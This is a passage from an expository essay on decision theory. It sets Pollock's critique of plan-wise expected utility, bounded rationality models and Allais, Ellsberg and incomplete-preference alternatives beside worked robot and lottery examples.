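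The robot would therefore prefer a certain late delivery, worth 0.8. If it ignored the missing probability and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, the plan would be worth 0.66/0.8 = 0.825, and the robot would choose it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever. This is worth the same as death with no further reward, so the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value. Otherwise, the two interpretations can disagree. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a perilous one with a reward of 2, but each perilous action carries a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent gets the reward. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t. Always choosing the safe action is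 worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing the perilous action is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better.

But 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. If the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance, the worst it can imagine after a break is a reward of 1 at every step. The perilous policy breaks off after k rewards with probability 1/2^(k+1). In that case, the rewards so far are worth 2 − 2/2^k, and the imagined ones add 1/2^k. Averaging the total over all k gives 4/3, so the agent prefers the perilous action. Assuming the worst makes the agent less cautious here because its worst case does not include death.

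Under the ignorance interpretation, a program that can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Under the death interpretation, approximating the value from below is not always possible when rewards can be negative. The ignorance interpretation is also closer to expected utility than it seems. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for utilities of 0 or more, the Choquet value equals an ordinary expected utility in which each broken-off history has the utility of its worst continuation.

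## The view that separate plans cannot be ranked by expected utility

A policy specifies an action for every history, but people and planning programs usually plan one thing at a time, first a route for this morning's parcel, for example, and then a visit to the charger. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that agents cannot choose between such limited plans just by comparing their expected utilities (he calls them expected values). He agrees that probabilities and utilities should guide choice, but thinks the usual theory applies them to the wrong objects.

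### Single acts

Pollock starts with the classical theory, in which an agent lists its available acts and picks the one with the highest expected utility. This goes wrong when acts interfere with each other, because choices that are each best on their own can be bad together. Suppose a delivery vehicle has to decide where to recharge, and whether to do so before or after delivering a package. Its battery is low, so recharging first looks better. But if it chooses a cheap charger across town, where other jobs will keep it all afternoon, it may do better to deliver the package first.

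Acts can also work together. An agent with a one-ton truck wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, but this might damage the truck's springs. Pollock gives no figures, so suppose each metal is worth 10 at its destination, each trip costs 2, and overloading the truck adds an expected 5 in damage.

| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Gold only | 10 − 2 = 8 |
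| Silver only | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Both on one trip | 20 − 2 − 5 = 13 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 20 − 4 = 16 |

The best single act is to carry both metals at once. But if the agent has time for two trips, it should take the gold alone, and the only reason is that doing so is part of a better plan.

A defender of evaluating acts singly could say that the value of taking the gold alone should include the value of the silver trip that will follow, much as Hibbard's formula values an action by the best that can follow it. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) instead defines an act's expected utility as that of performing it and none of the alternatives. The choice of definition matters little here, because an agent can count on the silver trip only if it has considered the two trips together.

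Pollock expects most planning researchers to agree that agents should evaluate plans, but he argues that they cannot justify this with a theory that evaluates acts one at a time, because a theory that evaluates plans makes different recommendations. This objection is weaker against Savage's theory, in which an act can be a whole plan.

### Plans that can always grow

An agent needs to choose between two plans only if they compete, which complicates the obvious repair of replacing acts with plans and choosing the plan with the highest expected utility. In Pollock's example, an office robot has to copy a document and take the copy to either of two offices. It could visit both, but only one copy is needed. Suppose delivering a copy adds 12 to utility, while going to the first office subtracts 2 and going to the second subtracts 4. The two plans are then worth 10 and 8, and visiting both offices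 is worth 12 − 6 = 6. Pollock counts two plans as competitors if merging them gives a plan worth less than at least one of them, so these two compete. The natural rule is to adopt a plan exactly when no competitor has a higher expected utility.

This rule seems to favour the first office. But suppose the robot could also recharge its battery, an unrelated errand worth 5. Going to the second office and then recharging is worth 13. This plan still competes with going to the first office, because doing all three things is worth only 11. So the rule forbids the robot to adopt the first plan. It also forbids the longer plan, because going to the first office and then recharging is worth 15. With another errand worth 5, the robot can go on:

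| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| First office | 10 |
| Second office, recharge | 13 |
| First office, recharge | 15 |
| Second office, recharge, another errand | 18 |
| First office, recharge, another errand | 20 |

Each plan competes with the one above it and is worth more than that plan. If the robot can always find another worthwhile errand, no limited plan is best, and the robot cannot adopt any plan under the rule.

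We might object that recharging has nothing to do with the document, so it should not affect the comparison. Pollock replies that we can't exclude plans that combine unrelated goals, because the plan to move the gold and silver on separate trips is one of them.

A better objection is that we should add the errand to both plans or to neither. The plan to visit the first office is then better by 2 either way, 10 to 8 without the errand and 15 to 13 with it. But this works only if the errand is worth the same in both plans. If the charger is near the second office, recharging might be worth 5 after a visit there and only 2 after a visit to the first office. The first plan is then better without the errand, 10 to 8, and worse with it, 12 to 13. So the robot has to know how much of its day to include before it can rank the plans. Pollock makes the same point about policies, arguing that the best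 policy for a larger decision problem may not contain the best policy for a part of it.

Competition doesn't determine a fixed list of alternatives either. Suppose someone planning a wedding wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing, but not two of either. A borrowed blue scarf competes with both a borrowed white scarf and a new blue brooch. But the white scarf and the brooch are compatible, so the blue scarf's competitors aren't alternatives to each other.

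### Plans for every situation

Pollock calls a policy for the rest of the agent's existence a universal plan. Such a plan already covers everything, so it can't be extended. Any two universal plans differ somewhere, so the agent can follow only one of them. Pollock finds it plausible at first that the agent can rank them by expected utility.

Pollock rejects them because no real agent could find the best one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can face 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, and its plan must give the best action for each. General rules could cover many situations at once, but he doesn't believe they would make the task manageable in the real world. An agent also cannot replan its whole life whenever it learns something. A planetary rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is too loose to drive on, or see a sandstorm coming and need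 shelter. It has to make small plans as these problems arise.

One of Pollock's puzzles shows how quickly the number of possible situations grows. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. If the arm succeeds, the player earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block, but only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block is greasy with probability 0.5. The player has 300 turns, and between turns can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Each block can be clean or greasy and on or off the table, so there are 2^600 possible situations.

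Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push of a button has a 0.55 chance of removing the block, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. If the first push fails, the block must be greasy, and another push has only a 0.1 chance of removing it. Since there are as many blocks as turns, the player can always use the turn better by pushing a new button.

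Pollock concludes that planners should consider only the situations their own plan might lead to. But the puzzle also shows that we can sometimes identify the best plan without going through the situations one by one, so the figure of 10^90 doesn't by itself prove that the search is hopeless.

Pollock also accepts that the usual theory can work for narrow tasks. If the designer can fix the problem in advance and only a few features matter, there may be a best plan that a program can find. His example is a mail-delivery robot. His argument concerns agents such as rovers, whose goals and information keep changing, so it doesn't affect the parcel robot's choice between the fast plan and the safe one.

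### Locally global planning

In Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, the agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into one master plan. The master plan is far smaller than a universal plan. For example, thirty plans with ten conditional instructions each make a master plan with 300 instructions, while a universal plan would need an instruction for each of the 2^300 combinations of their conditions.

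The agent then judges a new plan P by how much it adds to the master plan M:

marginal expected utility of P = EU(M + P) − EU(M)

An agent's existing plans can affect the value of a new plan, and the new plan can affect theirs. Recharging a battery adds little if the agent is about to replace it, and if a new plan makes an old one fail, the agent loses the old plan's value.

Sometimes the agent also has to delete a plan. A robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station should drop its plan to stop at the first one. An agent that planned to carry the gold and silver together has to delete that plan and add two others. Pollock's final rule therefore covers any change C:

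Make the change C exactly when EU(M after C) > EU(M).

The office robot might apply the rule like this, starting with no plans:

| Proposed change | EU before | EU after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add second office | 0 | 8 | Accept |
| Add recharging | 8 | 13 | Accept |
| Add first office as well | 13 | 11 | Reject |
| Replace second office with first | 13 | 15 | Accept |

If the charger were near the second office, the last change would lower the total from 13 to 12, so the robot would reject it. Either way, the robot can now act on a plan even though a longer one would be worth more.

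Pollock's agent acts on the best master plan it has found so far and keeps looking for improvements. Pollock does not require it to find the best possible plan, because the agent can usually improve an incomplete plan by deciding something the plan leaves open, and its reasoning about the world may never finish. A satisficing agent would stop at a plan that is good enough, but Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one.

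The rule still relies on expected utility. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, Pollock calls expected values the tool for evaluating plans, although he denies that agents can use them to compare plans directly. Comparing two master plans requires probabilities and cardinal utilities, as before. But in *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that an agent's values can't be based on its preferences, because this would be computationally impossible. He therefore can't simply rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for averaging, which starts from preferences.

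The rule can also make an agent miss opportunities it hasn't planned for. Suppose an errand worth 1 would drain the robot's battery, and a job worth 10 usually turns up after lunch. If the master plan contains nothing for the afternoon, adding the errand raises the plan's expected utility, so under the rule the robot should accept it. The battery may then be flat when the job arrives.

Pollock has a partial answer, because he allows agents to plan for goals they do not yet have. A traveller in tiger country carries a gun in case she meets a tiger, and values the gun according to how likely she is to meet one. Similarly, the robot could save its battery in case it needs the charge later. But it would then have to predict parts of its future that it has not planned, and small plans were attractive partly because they avoided that work.

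Checking every change against a large master plan could also take too long. Pollock hopes to avoid this with four assumptions:

- Working backwards from goals usually produces plans that are worth adopting.
- The expected utility of two merged plans is usually the sum of their separate expected utilities.
- The agent can detect exceptions with a manageable amount of reasoning.
- It can often fix them with small changes, such as reordering steps.

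The two offices are an exception to the second assumption, because merging plans worth 10 and 8 gives a plan worth 6. Pollock defends the assumption as a default, arguing that we can reasonably expect unrelated events not to affect each other until we have evidence that they do. He had not built a planner on these assumptions, and he left open whether an agent could find the exceptions efficiently.

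### The best policy as a standard

Defenders of expected utility can accept most of this without giving up their definition. A definition of the best policy can be correct even if no agent can find that policy, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody can calculate. On this view, expected utility over complete policies is the standard, and a master plan is one way to try to approach it.

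This view also explains what went wrong with the office robot. A plan for one delivery leaves the rest of the day open, so we should value it by the whole day it would lead to. If the robot will recharge anyway, the two delivery plans are worth 15 and 13, and we can't count the errand's value toward only one of them.

But this reply gives a limited agent little help. To value the whole day, the robot has to predict choices it hasn't made yet. Pollock wants to know what he should do "given that I am who I am", with his actual cognitive limits, not what an ideal agent would do. The reply answers his claim that there is no best plan, because there can be a best policy even if no limited plan is best, but it doesn't address his complaint that agents can't find best plans, which he treats as secondary.

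### Keeping to adopted plans

A limited agent needs a way to restrict what it thinks about, because the world can change while it is deciding. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the plans an agent has adopted provide one. (Martha Pollack and John Pollock are different people.) Once someone has decided to read a certain book today, she only has to work out how to get it, and she can ignore options that would leave no time for reading. Her plan can be incomplete, since she needn't decide how to pay until she reaches the bookshop.

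In their design, a filter removes options that conflict with the agent's plans. An override lets the agent reconsider a plan if a conflicting option looks important enough. They illustrate this with a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display:

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | It finds a much cheaper repair |
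| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding costs more than it gains |
| A slightly better spare tube, hard to compare | No | It uses the worse tube but saves valuable time |
| A slightly better spare tube, easy to compare | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |

No filter can avoid all such mistakes, because the robot would have to know what it would decide before it could tell whether reconsidering was worthwhile. The designer can only choose a habit that works well overall. Suppose reconsidering always lowers utility by 2 but also raises it by 30 in one case out of ten. The average gain is 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot should reconsider, although it will waste its time in nine cases out of ten.

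Bratman and colleagues accept that a well-designed agent will sometimes choose an option that it would have rejected after more thought. They also allow that maximising expected utility at every instant may be a plausible model for an agent without limits. For limited agents, expected utility can still be used to compare habits of deliberation, as in the last calculation. Their account also supplies something that Pollock's rule lacks. His rule determines which changes improve a master plan, but the agent still has to decide which changes are worth examining. (Their reason for keeping to a plan is the cost of thinking, not the risk that the agent's preferences will change.)

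### Charging for deliberation

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent faces a regress if it subtracts a penalty for thinking from its utilities and then maximises as usual. Finding the policy with the highest utility after the penalty is another optimisation problem, which also requires thinking. If the agent subtracts a penalty for that too, it faces a third problem, and so on.

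They suppose instead that the agent deliberates until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. To an observer, it then seems to trade utility against the cost of deliberation, although it never calculates that trade-off. Let Q(x) be the probability that it would choose option x without deliberating, and P(x) the probability after deliberating. The model chooses P to maximise

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

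The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting probabilities, and a higher α reduces the penalty for moving.

Suppose the office robot is equally likely to choose either office before it deliberates, and α is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the results are:

| Probability of first office | Expected utility | Deliberation cost | Net value |
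|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.73 | 9.46 | 0.22 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.39 | 8.61 |

The best probability is about 0.73. As α grows, the robot comes closer to always choosing the first office, and when α is 0 it keeps its starting probabilities.

The robot can produce these choices without comparing the offices. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility, here 10. So it always accepts the first office and accepts the second with probability 0.37. If it rejects an option, it draws again. The expected number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are, so the method helps when an agent has a million policies to choose from.

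Ortega and colleagues give up more of the standard theory than the other replies, because their agent sometimes picks the worse option even when utilities are known. Expected utility is still part of what the model maximises, and the agent approaches ordinary maximisation as α grows. But the model takes the options as given, so someone still has to decide whether "second office, then recharge" is one of them. It therefore doesn't resolve the problem of plans that can always be extended.

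### Ranking programs

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply expected utility to the programs a particular machine can run. They define perfect rationality as maximising expected utility at every instant, and argue that no agent can achieve it in a non-trivial environment because calculation takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move eventually might take 10^50 times too long, and would lose on time. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility over the environments it might face. This definition accounts for computation time, because a program that acts too late gets worse results.

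A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. This number is finite, so at least one program must have the highest expected utility. Pollock's argument about growing plans doesn't apply, because a program governs everything the machine does. Adding an errand to it produces another program, which is already one of those counted if it fits in memory.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules, which we can imagine a mail-sorting machine using to read addresses. Each rule takes a fixed time and has a fixed quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer. If the next letter arrives before the machine has an answer, the reward is 0.

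| Rule | Next letter in 6 seconds | Next letter in 8 seconds | Next letter at a random time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (2 seconds, quality 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium (5 seconds, quality 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow (7 seconds, quality 0.7) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

With a random deadline, the slow rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium rule is better, at 0.25. Running the quick rule first and then the medium one also gives 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. As with Poole's plans, the designer rather than the machine does this calculation.

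Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger range of programs. They therefore propose a weaker standard, under which a program need only match the best program when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. When the deadline is unknown, they run programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. In the example with three rules, this sequence on a machine four times as fast does better than the best program for the random deadline does on the original machine.

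The computer scientist Sanmay Das agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal, but raises two difficulties. It is unclear which problems a designer should expect the agent to face, and even when those problems are specified, finding the best program is usually intractable.

A program that carries out locally global planning is one of the programs a rover could run, and its merit depends on its expected utility compared with that of the others. No designer can search through all of them, so the practical course is to test the available programs on a sample of problems and replace the current one when another does better on average. This is much like Pollock's rule for improving a master plan, but applied to whole programs.

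## Views that give up one of the expected-utility axioms

Pollock and the other critics of ranking separate plans still use expected utility to compare master plans, habits of deliberation or whole programs. Other critics reject averaging utilities by probability. When the probabilities are known, anyone who wants a different ranking must give up at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The main candidates are independence, completeness and continuity. Some critics also deny that a rational agent needs a probability for every outcome.

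### Allais's two choices

Maurice Allais's objection to independence, published in 1953, uses two choices between lotteries. In each lottery, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

In the first choice, many people prefer A to B, and in the second, they prefer D to C. A guarantees a million dollars, while B carries a small risk of getting nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so D's much larger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance of winning.

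No utility function fits this pattern. If the agent maximises expected utility, preferring A to B requires

u($1M) > 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10 × u($5M) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1M) + 0.89 × u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives

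0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1M).

This is the opposite of what the first choice required. The proof holds however utility depends on money, so we can't explain the pattern by supposing that the fifth million is worth less than the first.

The table shows the conflict with independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

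People often stand by the pattern after hearing the argument against it. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) describes experiments from 1968 in which MacCrimmon asked people to choose between such lotteries and then to say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40 per cent chose Allais's pattern. The argument for that pattern was judged more logical by 80 per cent of subjects in one experiment and 50 per cent in another. A preference that survives the opposing argument is harder to dismiss as a slip than one people give up, though this doesn't prove that the pattern is rational.

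### Weighting by risk

Lara Buchak accepts Allais's pattern and has developed a theory that permits it. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) argues that utilities and probabilities leave out part of how an agent pursues its ends, because the agent must also decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires every rational agent to settle this by taking the average, but Buchak thinks rational agents can differ.

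Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the formula. List a plan's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The plan's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P(x₃ or better)) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + ...

The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. The formula weights each improvement over that outcome by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r is the risk function. The function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with probability 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.25, so the agent gives worse outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

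In Buchak's example, someone can take a dull job with utility 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has utility 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29, and 7 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10, so a cautious person takes the job. With r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88.

For Allais's lotteries, let the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p².

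| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, which is Allais's pattern. The reason is clearer in Easwaran's (2026) description of the formula in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, where the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. Moving from A to B raises the weight on getting nothing from 0 to 0.0199. Moving from C to D raises it from 0.9879 to 0.99, an increase of only 0.0021. The probability of getting nothing rises by 0.01 in both cases, but the weight rises over nine times as much when the agent would otherwise be certain of a million.

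The example works for a range of utilities. Let $0 have utility 0, $1M have utility 1, and $5M have utility k. With r(p) = p², the agent prefers D to C if k is above 1.21 and prefers A to B if k is below 2.99, so any k between these limits gives Allais's pattern. With r(p) = p, the agent prefers D to C only if k is above 1.1 and prefers A to B only if k is below 1.1, so no k gives the pattern.

Buchak's theory can also separate desire from caution in the parcel robot's indifference between a late parcel and a 0.8 chance of an early one. If the robot's risk function is r(p) = p², a late parcel has utility 0.8² = 0.64 rather than the 0.8 that expected utility theory would give it, and the robot's caution accounts for the difference. A single indifference isn't enough to determine both the utility and the risk function. But Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy axioms weaker than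 those for expected utility, they determine its probabilities, its risk function, and, up to the choice of zero and unit, its utilities.

### What risk weighting costs

In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on the other outcomes of the whole plan, so an agent can't replace part of the plan with a single number, as it can under expected utility.

Suppose a robot with r(p) = p² will toss a coin in the morning. If it lands heads, the robot gets a result worth 1. If it lands tails, the robot must choose in the afternoon between a certain result worth 0.3 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Taken alone, the gamble is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so the robot would choose the certain result. But before the toss, a plan to gamble after tails gives a 0.75 chance of 1, which is worth 0.5625. A plan to take the certain result is worth 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.7 = 0.475. The robot therefore plans to gamble, and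 would change its mind after tails if it then considered only the afternoon. Working backwards from the last decision no longer finds the plan that looks best at the start. (Whether such an agent harms itself depends on how it handles these changes of mind.)

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg use the same feature to attack Buchak's treatment of Allais. People want money for what it brings, and a million dollars could bring a house beside a lifelong friend or a house with lead in the soil. Each prize is therefore a gamble, and Buchak's formula should apply to the outcomes people ultimately care about. Thoma and Weisberg replace the utilities 0, 1 and 2 with bell curves centred on those values. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the Allais pattern. If the standard deviation is 0.1, x must be between 2.05 and 2.9, which rules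 out Buchak's own example of p². They also consider 0.1 implausibly small, because it makes the agent practically certain that its life would go better with the million than without it.

Buchak replies that $5M is probably worth less than twice as much as $1M, and that the curves should be lopsided because a million dollars will very likely make life good, with a small chance of something much worse. If $5M is worth 1.3 times as much as $1M, and the curves are skewed enough, p² gives Allais's pattern with a spread of up to 0.17. Buchak admits that such numbers are speculative. Her other reply is more convincing. People who consider Allais's choices treat the million as good in itself, and the reasoning in favour of A and D is about that simplified case. This defends the reasoning, but an agent that uses her theory, unlike one that uses expected utility, still has to trace each plan through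 to what it finally cares about.

James Joyce instead explains the pattern as a mistake. People give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and how they describe a choice affects what they count as a loss. A person offered a sure million may already think of it as theirs. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational but doubts that it accounts for everyone. In a study by Oliver (2003), 14 of 38 people showed Allais's pattern in choices about health. Seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. Both explanations probably apply to some people, but seven answers are too few to show which is more common.

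### Putting regret into the outcome

A defender of independence can instead accept Allais's pattern and change the description of the lotteries. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from D, who would probably have got nothing anyway. If so, "nothing, after turning down a sure million" and "nothing" are different outcomes, and removing the last column no longer makes B identical to D.

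We can calculate how bad the regret has to be. Let the regretful outcome have utility −δ, and let the other utilities be 0, 1 and k as before. Preferring D to C requires k to be above 1.1, and preferring A to B requires

δ > 10k − 11.

If $5M is worth twice as much as $1M, δ must be above 9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as the million is good. If $5M is worth 1.3 times as much, δ only has to be above 2. Regret could therefore explain the choices of people who care little about the extra $4M, but it is less likely to explain the choices of people who care a lot about it.

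Larry Temkin argues that a person might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so violate transitivity. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what a car offers, the description of the outcome should include the comparison. "Car A when B was available" and "car A when C was available" then become different options, and the violation disappears. But if we can always redescribe outcomes this way, no pattern of choice can violate the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we therefore need a principled way to decide when to redescribe an outcome.

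Under one principle, two outcomes would count as different only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. Regret meets this condition because it is unpleasant. But the principle also makes the theory less neutral, because we have to judge which preferences are reasonable before we can apply the axioms. An alternative is to treat expected utility as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires, rather than as a standard the agent could fail to meet. The axioms alone then give no grounds for criticising Allais's pattern or for recommending a plan.

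Redescription also seems to misrepresent someone who expects no regret and puts more weight on the worst case. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson take a middle position, in which the value of getting nothing can depend on what would have happened under another choice, whether or not the agent feels anything about it. They extend Jeffrey's theory to claims about what would have happened, and show that Allais's pattern of choices can then maximise the agent's expected value.

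### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's agent knows all the probabilities, but the agent in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example doesn't. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

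No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring red to black means that black has a probability below 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow", which has probability 2/3, to "red or yellow" means that yellow also has a probability below 1/3. But the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow, and the other two bets differ from them only in that both win if it is yellow.

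In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits this pattern. The agent has a set of probability functions, calculates a plan's expected utility under each, and values the plan at the lowest result:

V(plan) = the minimum, over all P in the set, of the sum over outcomes o of P(o under the plan) × u(o)

The agent then chooses the plan with the highest value, so the rule is called maxmin expected utility. Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let the set include every probability of black from 0 to 2/3.

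| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Its choices stay the same if it considers only less extreme possibilities. For example, if it thinks the probability of black is between 1/4 and 5/12, betting on black is worth 1/4 at worst and betting on "red or yellow" is worth 7/12 at worst, each still less than the alternative.

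In the table's version, this agent values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/3 however many black balls there are, so it prefers the toss to either bet. This preference violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with an option whose value does not depend on the unknown facts.

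An expected utility theorist can use the same coin to criticise the rule. If the agent may choose its own colour, it can always get a 1/3 chance of winning by tossing the coin to choose between black and yellow, so it has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. A simpler argument is that nothing suggests there are more black balls than yellow ones, so the agent can give each colour a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent within each pair of bets. Supporters of sets of probabilities reply that this treats an unknown mixture exactly like a known mixture of 30 black and 30 yellow, although the evidence is very different. They are right about the evidence, but it is less clear that the difference should affect a single bet for $100, because someone who has no idea which colour is more common has the same chance of winning with either urn.

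The rule can also be extremely cautious. Suppose the parcel robot assigns utility 0.5 to a late parcel and knows only that the chance of dry stairs is between 0.3 and 0.95. The fast plan's lowest expected utility is 0.3, so the robot takes the safe plan, and it would do the same if the upper limit were 0.999. The result depends on the least favourable way of resolving the uncertainty, as does the value that Wyeth and Hutter's agent gets from the Choquet integral.

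A milder rule gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. The fast plan is then worth 0.95 − 0.65α, so the robot takes it if α is below about 0.69. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys other proposals, in which the agent weights each probability function by its confidence in it or ignores the functions in which it has little confidence. These rules avoid maxmin's most extreme results, but the agent now needs an α or a measure of confidence, and deciding where these numbers should come from is at least as hard as deciding how likely the stairs are to be dry.

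### Options that an agent cannot compare

Suppose someone has to choose between a career as a dancer, which offers more room for self-expression, and a career as a doctor in a remote region, which does more for a community. She has thought about it for a long time and prefers neither. The completeness axiom then requires her to be indifferent, but she may instead find the careers incomparable.

Philosophers use small improvements to tell these cases apart. The dancer would prefer dancing with an extra $1,000 a year to dancing at her current salary. If she were indifferent between dancing at her current salary and being a doctor, then by transitivity she should prefer dancing with the extra money to being a doctor. If she still has no preference between dancing with the extra money and being a doctor, she was not indifferent before. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two identical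 banknotes will choose whichever comes with an extra penny.

The test isn't conclusive, because she might have a complete ranking that she can't perceive accurately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes a model of someone who can't tell two options apart unless their utilities differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and dancing is worth 10, medicine 10.9, and dancing with the extra money 11.1. She notices that the money improves dancing, because the gap is 1.1, but she can't tell medicine apart from either dancing option, because those gaps are only 0.9 and 0.2. She therefore passes the test for incomparability even though she has a single utility function.

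If the gaps in an agent's preferences are real, a set of utility functions can represent those preferences. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way, even if they are incomplete, as long as they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. If the agent's beliefs are also imprecise, the representation needs a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

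Suppose every utility function in the parcel robot's set assigns 1 to an early parcel and 0 to a lost one, while the values they assign to a late parcel cover the whole range from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows the expected utilities when a late parcel is worth 0.5 and when it is worth 0.8.

| Plan | Late parcel worth 0.5 | Late parcel worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.8 |
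| Third route | 0.8 | 0.86 |

The third route is better than both the fast plan and the safe one throughout the range, so the robot must take it if it is available. If it isn't, the robot may choose either of the other two, because it can't compare them.

With more options, we need to specify what "may choose" means. One rule permits any plan unless some other plan is better under every utility function. Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits only plans that are best under at least one. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, one for speed and one for saving its battery. Plan X scores 1 for speed and 0 for battery, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.4 on both. The first rule permits Z because neither X nor Y is better on both measures, but Levi's rule excludes it because it is best on neither. Levi's rule may seem harsh on a reasonable compromise, but both rules exclude Z if the agent can toss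 a fair coin between X and Y, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on both measures.

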